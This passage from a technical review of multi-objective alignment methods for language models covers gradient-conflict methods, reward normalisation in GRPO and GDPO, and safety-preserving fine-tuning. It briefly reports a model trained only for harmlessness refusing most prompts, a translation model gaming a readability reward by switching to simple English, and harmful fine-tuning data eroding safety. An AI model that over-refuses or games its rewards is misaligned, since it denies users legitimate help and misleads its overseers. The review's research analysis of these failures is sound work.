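Other tasks show similar damage. When Lu and Jiang trained the instruction-tuned model to write short programs, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as length fell from 73 tokens to 19. In summarisation, the average length fell from 44 tokens to about 4. The score for covering the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while the score for faithfulness rose, presumably because a four-token summary can contain few errors.

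The effect also appears in some models with about 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B and from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen3-8B-Base improved on all three objectives. But these models are small by current standards. The MATH-500 test set also has only about 100 problems, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

Safety is almost untested. Lu and Jiang include one safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, but the harmlessness reward began at 0.999 and stayed there, so the experiment could hardly have revealed a conflict with helpfulness. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues look for the source of that conflict in the training data. They prove that a training example reduces the conflict if and only if it meets a criterion they call reward consistency, which they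 check with reward models.

### How well covariance tracks the declines

The usual test for incompatible objectives is gradient conflict. On the three main models, the inner products between the objectives' gradients were mostly positive or close to zero, so this test would not have detected a problem. The covariance law was supposed to be a better test, but its results are mixed.

Its best case is IFEval, the instruction-following test. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total score on 42% of the training prompts, far more than any other objective, and it ended slightly below its starting value. But the law concerns the average covariance, which was slightly positive. The helpfulness reward here is effectively a word count, since it rises with length up to 150 words, so it directly conflicts with conciseness.

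On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 under the weighted sum, even though its covariance was almost never negative. The declines in programming and summarisation also occurred despite positive average covariances. Conversely, helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.39 to 0.72, although its average covariance over the run was very slightly negative.

Lu and Jiang attribute the missed declines to the law being local, meaning that it describes a single update. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they measured the covariance throughout training. If every small update raises accuracy, a long series of them should raise it too. Either the real updates differed too much from the idealised one, or accuracy on the training problems behaved differently from accuracy on the test problems.

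Unlike the idealised update, which changes the policy for each prompt separately, a real update changes parameters that all prompts share. Learning to be brief on an easy problem can therefore shorten the working on a hard one, which could lower accuracy without any negative covariance within a prompt. The gradient measurements count somewhat against this explanation, though, because gradients reflect shared parameters.

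Overfitting seems at least as plausible. About 300 problems were available for training, so 315 updates at 32 problems per batch made more than 30 passes through them. A model trained to be brief could learn to recall those answers with little working, which would keep its training accuracy high but make it worse at new problems. Lu and Jiang report only test results, so we can't tell from their data whether the model overfit.

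Covariance is a better measure of how fast an objective improves. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 updates, and the covariance averaged 0.057. After accuracy levelled off, the covariance averaged 0.009. Part of that drop is automatic, because a reward that nearly every response earns has little variance and can't covary strongly with anything.

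### Adjusting the weights during training

Lu and Jiang turn the law into a method that raises an objective's weight when its covariance gets too low. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, called it Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation, and the October revision calls it COVER. After each update, the method takes the group of responses to each prompt and computes the covariance between an objective's reward and the strength with which the update reinforced each response. It averages this over the batch and then over time, to reduce noise, and compares the result c̄ with a target c*. If c̄ is below the target, the weight changes by

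w ← w exp(0.05 (c* − c̄)).

Otherwise the weight stays the same. An objective that remains 0.1 below its target gains about 0.5% in weight per update, which doubles the weight in roughly 140 updates. Weights never decrease, although a weight's share of the total can. COVER adds very little computation because, unlike methods that compare gradients, it doesn't need a separate gradient for each objective.

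In single runs on the Qwen2.5 base model, COVER cut the fall in accuracy from 0.14 to 0.04. The result did not replicate well when Lu and Jiang ran three random seeds. With their default accuracy target of 0.15, final accuracy was 0.351, compared with 0.358 for the plain weighted sum, and the fall from the peak was slightly larger. Raising the target to 0.40 increased final accuracy to 0.435, but accuracy then had 74% of the total weight, and responses had grown from 116 tokens to 189. This looks more like giving up brevity for accuracy than avoiding the trade-off between them, and Lu and Jiang say that COVER protects accuracy but makes responses less concise.

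The best target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, though accuracy under the weighted sum varied so much between seeds that the size of the gain is uncertain. A target of 0.40, the best setting for the smaller model, made accuracy fall further from its peak than it did under the weighted sum. A developer who adopts COVER therefore still has to tune a target for each objective, and a target doesn't obviously express an objective's priority the way a weight does.

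Low covariance is also ambiguous, as the two-response example showed. On GSM8K, COVER raised the weight on accuracy in 77% of updates, mostly because accuracy had levelled off near its maximum. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the weight on harmlessness in every update, taking it from 0.33 to 2.25 overall, although harmlessness never dropped below 0.999. This caused no visible problem, since a reward that hardly varies has little influence at any weight. But if the prompts later became harder, harmlessness would have nearly seven times the weight originally chosen for it.

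COVER adjusts weights too slowly when an objective collapses. In the summarisation task, coverage lost almost half its value in the first ten updates, while COVER raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. Coverage ended as low as it did under the weighted sum. More weight can't restore a behaviour that no longer appears in the sampled responses. Other adaptive schemes, discussed in a later section, change weights in response to different signals.

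### Why models might differ

The covariance law doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 responded so differently to the same training. For this, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that

½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V)

for some positive μ. Here V is the policy's average total score and V* is the best achievable one. If the condition holds, the gradient can vanish only when the score is as high as possible, so training can't stall at a mediocre policy. Lu and Jiang derive the value

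μ = (1/2B) [ s* γ p*/(1 − p*) − 2Bσ_max ].

In this formula, p* is the policy's probability of giving the highest-scoring response, s* is that response's score, and B is a limit on the size of any score. The quantity γ is larger when the gradients from the response's individual tokens point in similar directions, and σ_max measures how strongly a change in the parameters can affect the model's outputs. The proposed explanation is that training stalls when the model rarely produces the best response or its token-level gradients cancel out.

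However, the formula can't distinguish between models, because μ is never positive under the paper's own assumptions. One assumption limits every token's probability to at most 1 − ε for any policy short of the optimum, so a response of L tokens has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^L, and p*/(1 − p*) is at most 1/(εL). By its definition, γ is at most √2 ε√L σ_max. Since s* is at most B, the first term in the brackets is at most √2 Bσ_max/√L, which is smaller than the 2Bσ_max subtracted from it. Because μ is therefore negative, every model satisfies the inequality, and satisfying it provides no guarantee.

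The intuition behind it is sounder. If a policy had a separate adjustable score (a logit) for each response, the gradient for that logit would be p(y)(s(y) − s̄). A response with a one-in-a-million probability would barely affect the update, however good it was. This fits the previous section's finding that two rewards combine well when the model already produces responses that satisfy both. We don't know whether it explains the gap between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Lu and Jiang say that the token-level quantities require too much computation for modern models, and their training method based on aligning token gradients brought no improvement. Even a positive μ would only ensure that the total score converges, and accuracy could still fall.

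In their results, Qwen3-8B-Base's responses shrank from about 1,900 tokens to about 650 while its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80. The four other models of similar size ended with responses of around 100 tokens, and each finished below its peak accuracy. Repeating the runs with a fixed length target would show how much of the difference comes from the conciseness reward.

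## Conflicting gradients and methods that remove the conflict

Two objectives have conflicting gradients when g₁ · g₂ is negative. A small gradient step on either loss alone then raises the other. Lu and Jiang rarely saw this conflict in the maths runs where accuracy fell, so objectives can interfere without it. Other researchers often find conflicting gradients, and have designed methods that replace the plain sum of the gradients with a combination meant to improve every objective at once.

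### When a conflict does harm

A step on the plain sum changes the parameters by −η(g₁ + g₂). To first order, this changes the first loss by

−η g₁ · (g₁ + g₂) = −η(|g₁|² + g₁ · g₂),

where |g₁| is the length of g₁. The first loss therefore rises only if g₁ · g₂ is below −|g₁|². A milder conflict slows the objective down without reversing it.

If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), their inner product is −0.5, so they conflict. Descending along their sum, (0.5, 1), still lowers the first loss, but at a rate of 0.5 per unit of learning rate instead of the 1 that g₁ alone would give. If g₂ is (−3, 1), the inner product is −3 and the sum is (−2, 1), so the first loss rises at a rate of 2 while the second falls at a rate of 7.

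Dividing the condition by |g₁||g₂| shows that the first loss rises when the cosine of the angle between the gradients is below −|g₁|/|g₂|. A cosine can't go below −1, so only the objective with the shorter gradient can get worse. At a cosine of −0.1, it gets worse only if the other gradient is more than ten times as long. Objectives that the model already meets well tend to have short gradients, so they are the most at risk of getting worse.

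Weights change the lengths of the gradients, so they can cause this harm or remove it. When two gradients conflict, both losses fall if w₁/w₂ lies between |g₁ · g₂|/|g₁|² and |g₂|²/|g₁ · g₂|. For the milder pair, this range is 0.5 to 2.5, which includes equal weights. For g₂ = (−3, 1), it is only 3 to 3.33. Some ratio always works unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but the range moves as the gradients change during training.

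### How the methods choose a direction

PCGrad, short for projected conflicting gradients, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ by

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂/|g₂|²) g₂

and treats g₂ in the same way. With g₂ = (−3, 1), the gradients become (0.1, 0.3) and (0, 1), and their sum is (0.1, 1.3). The first loss now falls at a rate of 0.1 and the second at a rate of 1, so both improve, although the second had been falling at a rate of 7. PCGrad also changes the milder pair, where the plain sum was doing no harm. With more than two objectives it projects against each of the others in random order, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

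The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. As *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) explains, if the combined gradient is non-zero, it gives a step that lowers every loss. If it is zero, no small step can lower every loss, and the point is called Pareto stationary. In the example, the weights are 13/17 and 4/17, the combined gradient is (1/17, 4/17), and both losses fall at a rate of 1/17. The rates are equal because MGDA improves all objectives with non-zero weight equally fast, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*.

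With small enough steps, MGDA never makes an objective worse, so it satisfies sense (b), but it doesn't let the developer choose the trade-off. For example, with a single parameter a and losses (a − 1)² and (a + 1)², MGDA moves from a = 3 to a = 1 and stops, but doesn't move if it starts at a = 0.5.

MGDA can also stop too early. An objective with a nearly zero gradient gets nearly all the weight, because that makes the combined gradient small. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) demonstrates this with two losses that share an optimum, one a simple bowl and the other a steep valley around a circle. MGDA stalls on the floor of the valley, where the second loss's gradient vanishes. That point is Pareto stationary but not Pareto optimal, since the shared optimum is better on the first loss and no worse on the second.

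One way around this is to rescale the gradients first. Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, divides each gradient by |g|^p, with p equal to 1 or 2, before looking for the shortest combination. Objectives with longer gradients then improve faster, in proportion to |g|^p. With two objectives and p = 1, the shortest combination is always the average of the two rescaled gradients, because both have unit length. With two objectives and p = 2, the method gives exactly PCGrad's direction if the gradients conflict.

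MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by its loss to compute the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. Because of this mismatch, it no longer guarantees that every loss falls. On the valley problem it reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA with unit-length gradients and 1,201 for equal fixed weights.

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) searches within a distance c|g₀| of the average gradient g₀, where c is a number from 0 up to 1, and takes the update that maximises the smallest rate of improvement among the losses. In the example, c = 0.4 gives the direction (−0.55, 0.5). The first loss still rises, about half as fast as under g₀, and falls only if c exceeds 0.89. However, every small enough CAGrad step lowers the average loss, which MGDA isn't designed to do.

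The table compares these methods on g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 1), with every update scaled to the same length. It also includes one-sided projection, which leaves g₁ unchanged and removes the part of g₂ that opposes g₁.

| Method | Weight on g₁ relative to g₂ | Change in first loss | Change in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.00 | +0.89 | −3.13 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | 1.89 | +0.74 | −2.90 |
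| CAGrad, c = 0.9 | 3.01 | −0.01 | −0.96 |
| PCGrad, or GAPO with p = 2 | 3.08 | −0.08 | −0.77 |
| GAPO with p = 1 | 3.16 | −0.16 | −0.51 |
| MGDA | 3.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| One-sided projection | 4.00 | −0.71 | +1.41 |

Every row is a weighted sum of the same two gradients, and the methods differ only in the ratio of the weights. Unlike ordinary scalarisation, they use a rule to recompute that ratio at each step.

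### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B, an open model that had already been through SFT. They trained the model with PPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then used the same two reward models to score responses to about 8,200 test prompts. They also trained on each reward alone, so sense (a) can be tested.

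| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 80% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

Training on either reward alone made the model much worse on the other objective, and the model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO improved on the starting model on both objectives, so it passed in sense (b). It fell short of each single-reward run on that run's own objective, by about 2 points on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness. On a second set of prompts, from HH-RLHF, GAPO with p = 1 scored 12.56 on helpfulness, compared with 9.44 for the helpfulness-only model, so the shortfall in sense (a) on helpfulness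 depends on the prompts.

Since there were only two objectives, GAPO with p = 1 simply added unit-length gradients. Updating with this sum never raises either loss to first order, because u₁ · (u₁ + u₂) = 1 + cos θ is never negative for unit vectors u₁ and u₂ at an angle θ. GAPO's advantage over MGDA therefore shows the value of normalising the gradients, but gives little evidence about the search for the shortest combination, which would matter only with three or more objectives.

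A developer who wants unequal priorities can use P-GAPO, a variant that puts fixed weights on the unit-length gradients. Unlike the original method, it does not guarantee that neither objective gets worse. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the objective with the smaller weight gets worse whenever the cosine is below −0.25. Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with an ordinary weighted sum of rewards at four helpfulness weights. P-GAPO did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

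Scoring a policy with the same reward models used to train it could reward it for exploiting their flaws. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare responses on 129 helpfulness prompts and 83 harmlessness prompts, and GAPO with p = 1 did well on both. To save memory, they computed gradients only for the model's last layer, so the guarantee that both objectives improve covers only that layer's parameters.

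*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies CAGrad to DPO. Its method, RACO, gives each objective its own preference pairs and DPO loss, and replaces the average gradient with g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ, where the wᵢ are weights chosen by the user. CAGrad adds a correction of length c|g₀| to g₀, in the direction of a second mixture, Σ pᵢgᵢ. Chen and colleagues found that this correction often favoured the objective the user had given less weight, so they limit each pᵢ to at most wᵢ. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, correction coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2.

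Only the direction of the mixture matters, because RACO restores the correction to its full length afterwards. The limit therefore has no effect when the correction consists entirely of the second gradient, since capping that gradient's coefficient at 0.2 leaves the direction unchanged. The limit can help in less one-sided cases, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments it helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

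One task used to test RACO was summarising Reddit posts, with preferences for quality and for brevity. In 60% of the 92,858 examples, the better summary was the longer one, so the two objectives favoured different summaries. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the DPO gradient, so no weighting can lower both losses on such an example. Any joint improvement has to come from examples where the objectives agree or from generalisation. (A later section covers how chosen and rejected responses can also interfere inside a single DPO loss.) Across five weight settings on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO reached better trade-offs than a plain weighted sum of the DPO losses and than AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO was the only one of the three that also improved brevity.

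The safety results are less uniform. Chen and colleagues trained four models on BeaverTails, a set of preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and asked GPT-5.1 to choose between RACO's responses and each baseline's, giving priority to harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons. With a weight of 0.2, it won 48% and 46% against the two baselines on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, and 58% and 43% on the Qwen base model. Every reported win rate is a multiple of 1/166, which suggests 83 prompts with ties counted as half a win. If so, the standard error is about 5 points, and win rates between 40% and 60% don't show which method is better. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's priority on harmlessness, because RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness.

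### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

The clearest use for projection is in fine-tuning services, where customers supply their own training data. A small share of harmful examples in that data can undo a model's safety training. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety loss on 100 trusted examples. When the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, the method projects the customer's gradient to remove the conflict and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. To first order, the customer's data then can't raise the safety loss, although the step can raise the customer's loss, as in the last row of the earlier table.

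Their gradient measurements show that the conflict comes from the harmful examples. The cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. By the harm condition, at a cosine of −0.05 an equally weighted sum would raise the safety loss only if the customer's gradient were more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. That is plausible here because SafeGrad's safety loss is a KL divergence from the original, already safe model on the trusted examples, so its gradient is exactly zero at the start and grows only as the model drifts.

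In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. They then measured the share of unsafe responses to 1,000 harmful prompts. The accuracy column gives the average over five proportions of harmful data.

| Method | Unsafe responses, 5% harmful data | Unsafe responses, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
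|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

The pattern held on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where SafeGrad averaged 2.9% and 5.8% unsafe responses. Raising the weight on the safety gradient from 0.5 to 100 reduced unsafe responses only from 4.4% to 3.4% and lowered accuracy by about one point, so there was little trade-off between safety and classifying reviews. The projection removes something the developer never wanted the model to learn, which is easier than balancing two legitimate goals.

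The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection, because SafeGrad differs from simple mixing in other ways. Mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 others gives them about 9% of the weight, whereas SafeGrad gives the safety gradient the same weight as the customer's gradient. SafeGrad also uses a KL loss, and with 10 safety examples, replacing it with ordinary imitation of refusals raised unsafe responses from 4.6% to 31.5%. The main comparisons don't include the natural control, a weighted sum with the same KL loss and no projection.

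*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) randomly chooses which of the two conflicting gradients to project, so that neither objective has a permanent advantage. The resulting update can still raise one of the losses. With g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 1), projecting only g₁ raises the first loss at a rate of 2.9, and projecting only g₂ raises the second at a rate of 2. On average over the two choices, the first loss rises. PCGrad avoids this by projecting both gradients before adding them.

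### Could tuned fixed weights do as well?

If all these methods are weighted sums with changing weights, well-chosen fixed weights might be enough. Two studies support this. In large experiments on language and vision tasks, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, 2022) found that specialised optimisers gave no improvement beyond what traditional training could achieve. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) reports that adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matches or beats these optimisers, and suggests that the optimisers partly act as regularisers. If so, some of their advantage over a poorly regularised baseline would come from regularisation rather than from removing conflict.

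RACO's convergence theorem gives the objection some theoretical support. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, RACO can converge only to critical points of the weighted loss Σ wᵢLᵢ, where the weighted gradient is zero. Ordinary training on that loss is also meant to reach such a point. RACO may get there faster or find a different critical point, but it can't converge to a trade-off that ordinary training on the weighted loss would move away from. By contrast, MGDA can stop at any Pareto stationary point, including balanced solutions like those that fixed weights missed in Hu and colleagues' narrow linear networks.

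The path that training takes can affect the resulting model even when two methods would eventually reach the same optimum. Post-training is often short, and the earlier example with separate parameters showed how far two objectives can be from a shared optimum when training stops early. This is probably the best argument for using adaptive methods in language models, but it also implies that a longer run or a better learning rate could shrink their advantage.

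Few studies have tested these methods directly on language models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B by DPO on four objectives: instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They measured each model's net win rate, its wins minus its losses against the best response in the dataset, with GPT-4o as judge. MGDA-Decoupled beat equal fixed weights on all four objectives for both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On Gemma, it was the only method that significantly improved overall quality over the starting model, by 2.3 points. This is weaker evidence for the method than a significant improvement over equal weights would be. They also didn't tune the fixed weights, so the experiment doesn't test the objection from 2022.

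Vári-Kakas and colleagues give reasons to expect small differences in this setup. The four sets of preference pairs came from the same responses, and objectives such as honesty and truthfulness overlap. They also used β = 0.5, and the pull towards a shared reference model can make the gradients more similar. GAPO and RACO provide a harder test by training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both sweep several fixed weights, so their baselines are stronger than a single arbitrary setting. A finer sweep or a separately tuned learning rate might still close some of the gap.

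The reinforcement learning evidence is discouraging, since at least three of the four gradient methods in Lu and Jiang's comparison left the instruction-tuned model less accurate than it was at the start. Those runs had so few conflicts that the methods had little to correct. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that refuse harmless requests. PCGrad didn't reproduce the gain from the paper's own projection method. The paper's explanation is that training on refusals can affect harmless prompts even when the inner product of the average gradients isn't negative.

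PCGrad looks more useful where ordinary training fails badly. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) describes safety training restricted to selected attention heads, which move information between tokens. When training used the heads most prone to conflict, a Mistral model scored 27.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. PCGrad raised that to 51.4%. Training the least conflicted heads with PCGrad gave 53.5%, so avoiding the conflict worked slightly better than correcting it. In *ACE-SQL* (2026), one model learns both to select the relevant parts of a database and to write queries for it. Adding the two gradients directly could make the model worse at both tasks, and the paper presents PCGrad as necessary for stable training. In both studies, a smaller weight on one loss might also have prevented the damage.

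### Noise, Adam and cost

Training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so the measured angle between two gradients is noisy. Suppose two objectives each have a true gradient of 1 along a single parameter, but the batch estimates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. The estimates will have opposite signs in about 47% of batches. In those batches, PCGrad would cancel the whole update even though the true gradients are identical.

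Two unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time, so reports of frequent conflict are hard to interpret. *ACE-SQL* finds that the share of gradient pairs with a negative cosine stays high throughout training, and Gao and colleagues find negative inner products in a large fraction of steps. The size of the cosine, averaged over many batches, is more informative than how often it is negative, and the ratio of the gradients' lengths is also needed to tell whether the conflict does harm.

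The optimiser can also undo a guarantee. Adam, the standard choice for language models, divides each coordinate of the update by a running average of that coordinate's recent size. On the first step this leaves only the signs, so PCGrad's (0.1, 1.3) becomes (1, 1). The second loss, whose gradient is g₂ = (−3, 1), then rises at a rate of 2, although PCGrad's original direction would have lowered it. *MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rescaling alone can reverse the effect of a step only when there is more than one objective. SafeGrad and MGDA-Decoupled both pass their combined gradients to a version of Adam, so their first-order properties hold only roughly in the actual runs.

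Adam also makes methods that change the objectives' weights over time less effective, because its running average mixes gradients from earlier weights with current ones. MAdam keeps separate running averages for each objective and each pair of objectives, then combines them using the current weights. On a robot-arm task with seven outputs, it cut the average error of a fixed weighted sum from 10.99 to 10.00. Liu and colleagues tested MAdam on vision, robotics, physics and medical imaging, so its value for language models is unknown. With three objectives, it stores six extra numbers for every shared parameter, or 42 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters.

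Even without that correction, these methods need more computation and memory than a weighted sum. A sum of losses needs only one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, while a separate gradient for each objective needs its own pass and storage. Solving for the weights adds little by comparison, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues found this overhead negligible with four objectives. Yi and colleagues measured GPU memory use at 7.3 gigabyte-hours for ordinary fine-tuning, 14.4 for SafeGrad with an imitation loss, and 27.7 for SafeGrad with the KL loss, which also requires running the original model. When 20% of the data was harmful, SafeGrad produced 11.7% unsafe responses with the imitation loss and 4.4% with the KL loss.

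## How normalising rewards changes what the weights mean

In GRPO, adjusting the balance between objectives takes less compute through the rewards than through the gradients, because GRPO combines all the rewards into one advantage per response before computing any gradient. Depending on how the rewards are normalised, a weight applies either to one point of raw reward or to one standard deviation of it.

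### What GRPO does to a sum

With several rewards, GRPO first adds them into a total R = Σ wₖrₖ for each response. It then normalises the total within the group of responses to the same prompt:

A = (R − mean R) / std R.

Every response in a group has the same divisor, so within the group, a reward with weight 2 still moves the advantage twice as much per point as a reward with weight 1.

However, the divisor differs between prompts, and this loses information. Suppose the model gives two responses to each prompt, and two binary rewards score them. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. A response that meets two goals therefore gets no more reinforcement than a response that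 meets one, as long as the other response in each pair meets neither. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a collapse of different reward combinations into identical advantages.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with groups of two, only the sign of the difference in reward matters. They use the population standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±1. The sample standard deviation, used in the examples below, gives ±0.707. Larger groups keep more information. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1, 0 and 1, so the response that meets both goals gets the highest advantage. But totals of (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2) still give identical advantages, because GRPO divides by each group's spread.

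The collapse also occurs with continuous rewards. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trains models to caption images with rewards for precision, coverage and fluency, and proves that a response's advantage depends on its three scores only through their sum. This would be true even without normalisation because, as the formula for the optimal policy showed, responses with the same total are indistinguishable under a weighted sum.

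Adding raw rewards also lets the one that varies most dominate. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The first reward would have little effect, because an objective improves only as far as it covaries with what training reinforces.

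### Normalising each reward first

GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

A = Σ wₖ (rₖ − mean rₖ) / std rₖ.

A reward that is the same for every response in the group contributes nothing to a response's sum of normalised rewards. GDPO then subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without this step. Ichihara and colleagues had used the same per-reward normalisation a few months earlier, without the batch step.

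The table works through the two-response cases with equal weights, before the batch step.

| Rewards of first response | Rewards of second response | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −0.707, 0.707 | −1.414, 1.414 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Meeting two goals now earns twice the reinforcement of meeting one. In the last row, two responses that each meet a different goal still tie. With two equally weighted rewards, GDPO separates responses with the same total only if the rewards have different standard deviations in the group. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO can separate responses with equal totals, but their example doesn't show this. Its three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so the two normalised rewards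 are equal and opposite and cancel for every response.

GDPO is still a weighted sum, but the weight on a point of reward is now wₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is the reward's standard deviation on that prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that this implicit weighting leaves the gradients as susceptible to interference as before. The weights vary from prompt to prompt. With four responses and binary rewards they vary little, because σₖ is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it isn't zero. With 16 responses, σₖ is 0.25 for a reward that only one response earns and 0.52 for a reward that half of them earn, so a point of the rarer reward counts for about twice as much.

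The benefit is that the units of a reward stop mattering, because multiplying a reward by ten or adding a constant to it leaves the normalised values unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually produced simple English instead of Japanese. Its average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, so accuracy failed in sense (b). With separate normalisation, readability ended at 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66, both slightly higher than at the start. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the resulting translations beat the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO. A smaller weight on readability might have had the same effect, but the researchers would have had to search for it.

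Separate normalisation can also magnify differences that don't matter. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* gives the example of a length reward that lies between 0.61 and about 0.76 for every acceptable response. If all four responses to a prompt are acceptable, GDPO scales these small differences to the same spread as any other reward. Such magnification becomes more likely as objectives level off. On a tool-calling task trained with GRPO, *SAW* (2026) finds that correctness levels off quickly while format keeps changing. GDPO would give any small remaining differences in correctness on a prompt as much influence as large ones.

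One remedy is to measure each reward's mean and spread once and keep them fixed. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) measures both on the model after SFT, because statistics updated during reinforcement learning shift sharply early on. Each weight then applies to a constant amount of its reward, though that amount may suit the model less well later in training.

### GDPO on tool calling

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched a reference. The format reward was 1 if the reasoning, tool calls and final response appeared in the required structure, and 0 otherwise. Each run lasted 100 steps, with four responses per question. The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard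 test of tool use, averaged over five runs.

| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, by 2.6 and 4.3 percentage points on the smaller model and by 1.7 and 0.6 points on the larger one.

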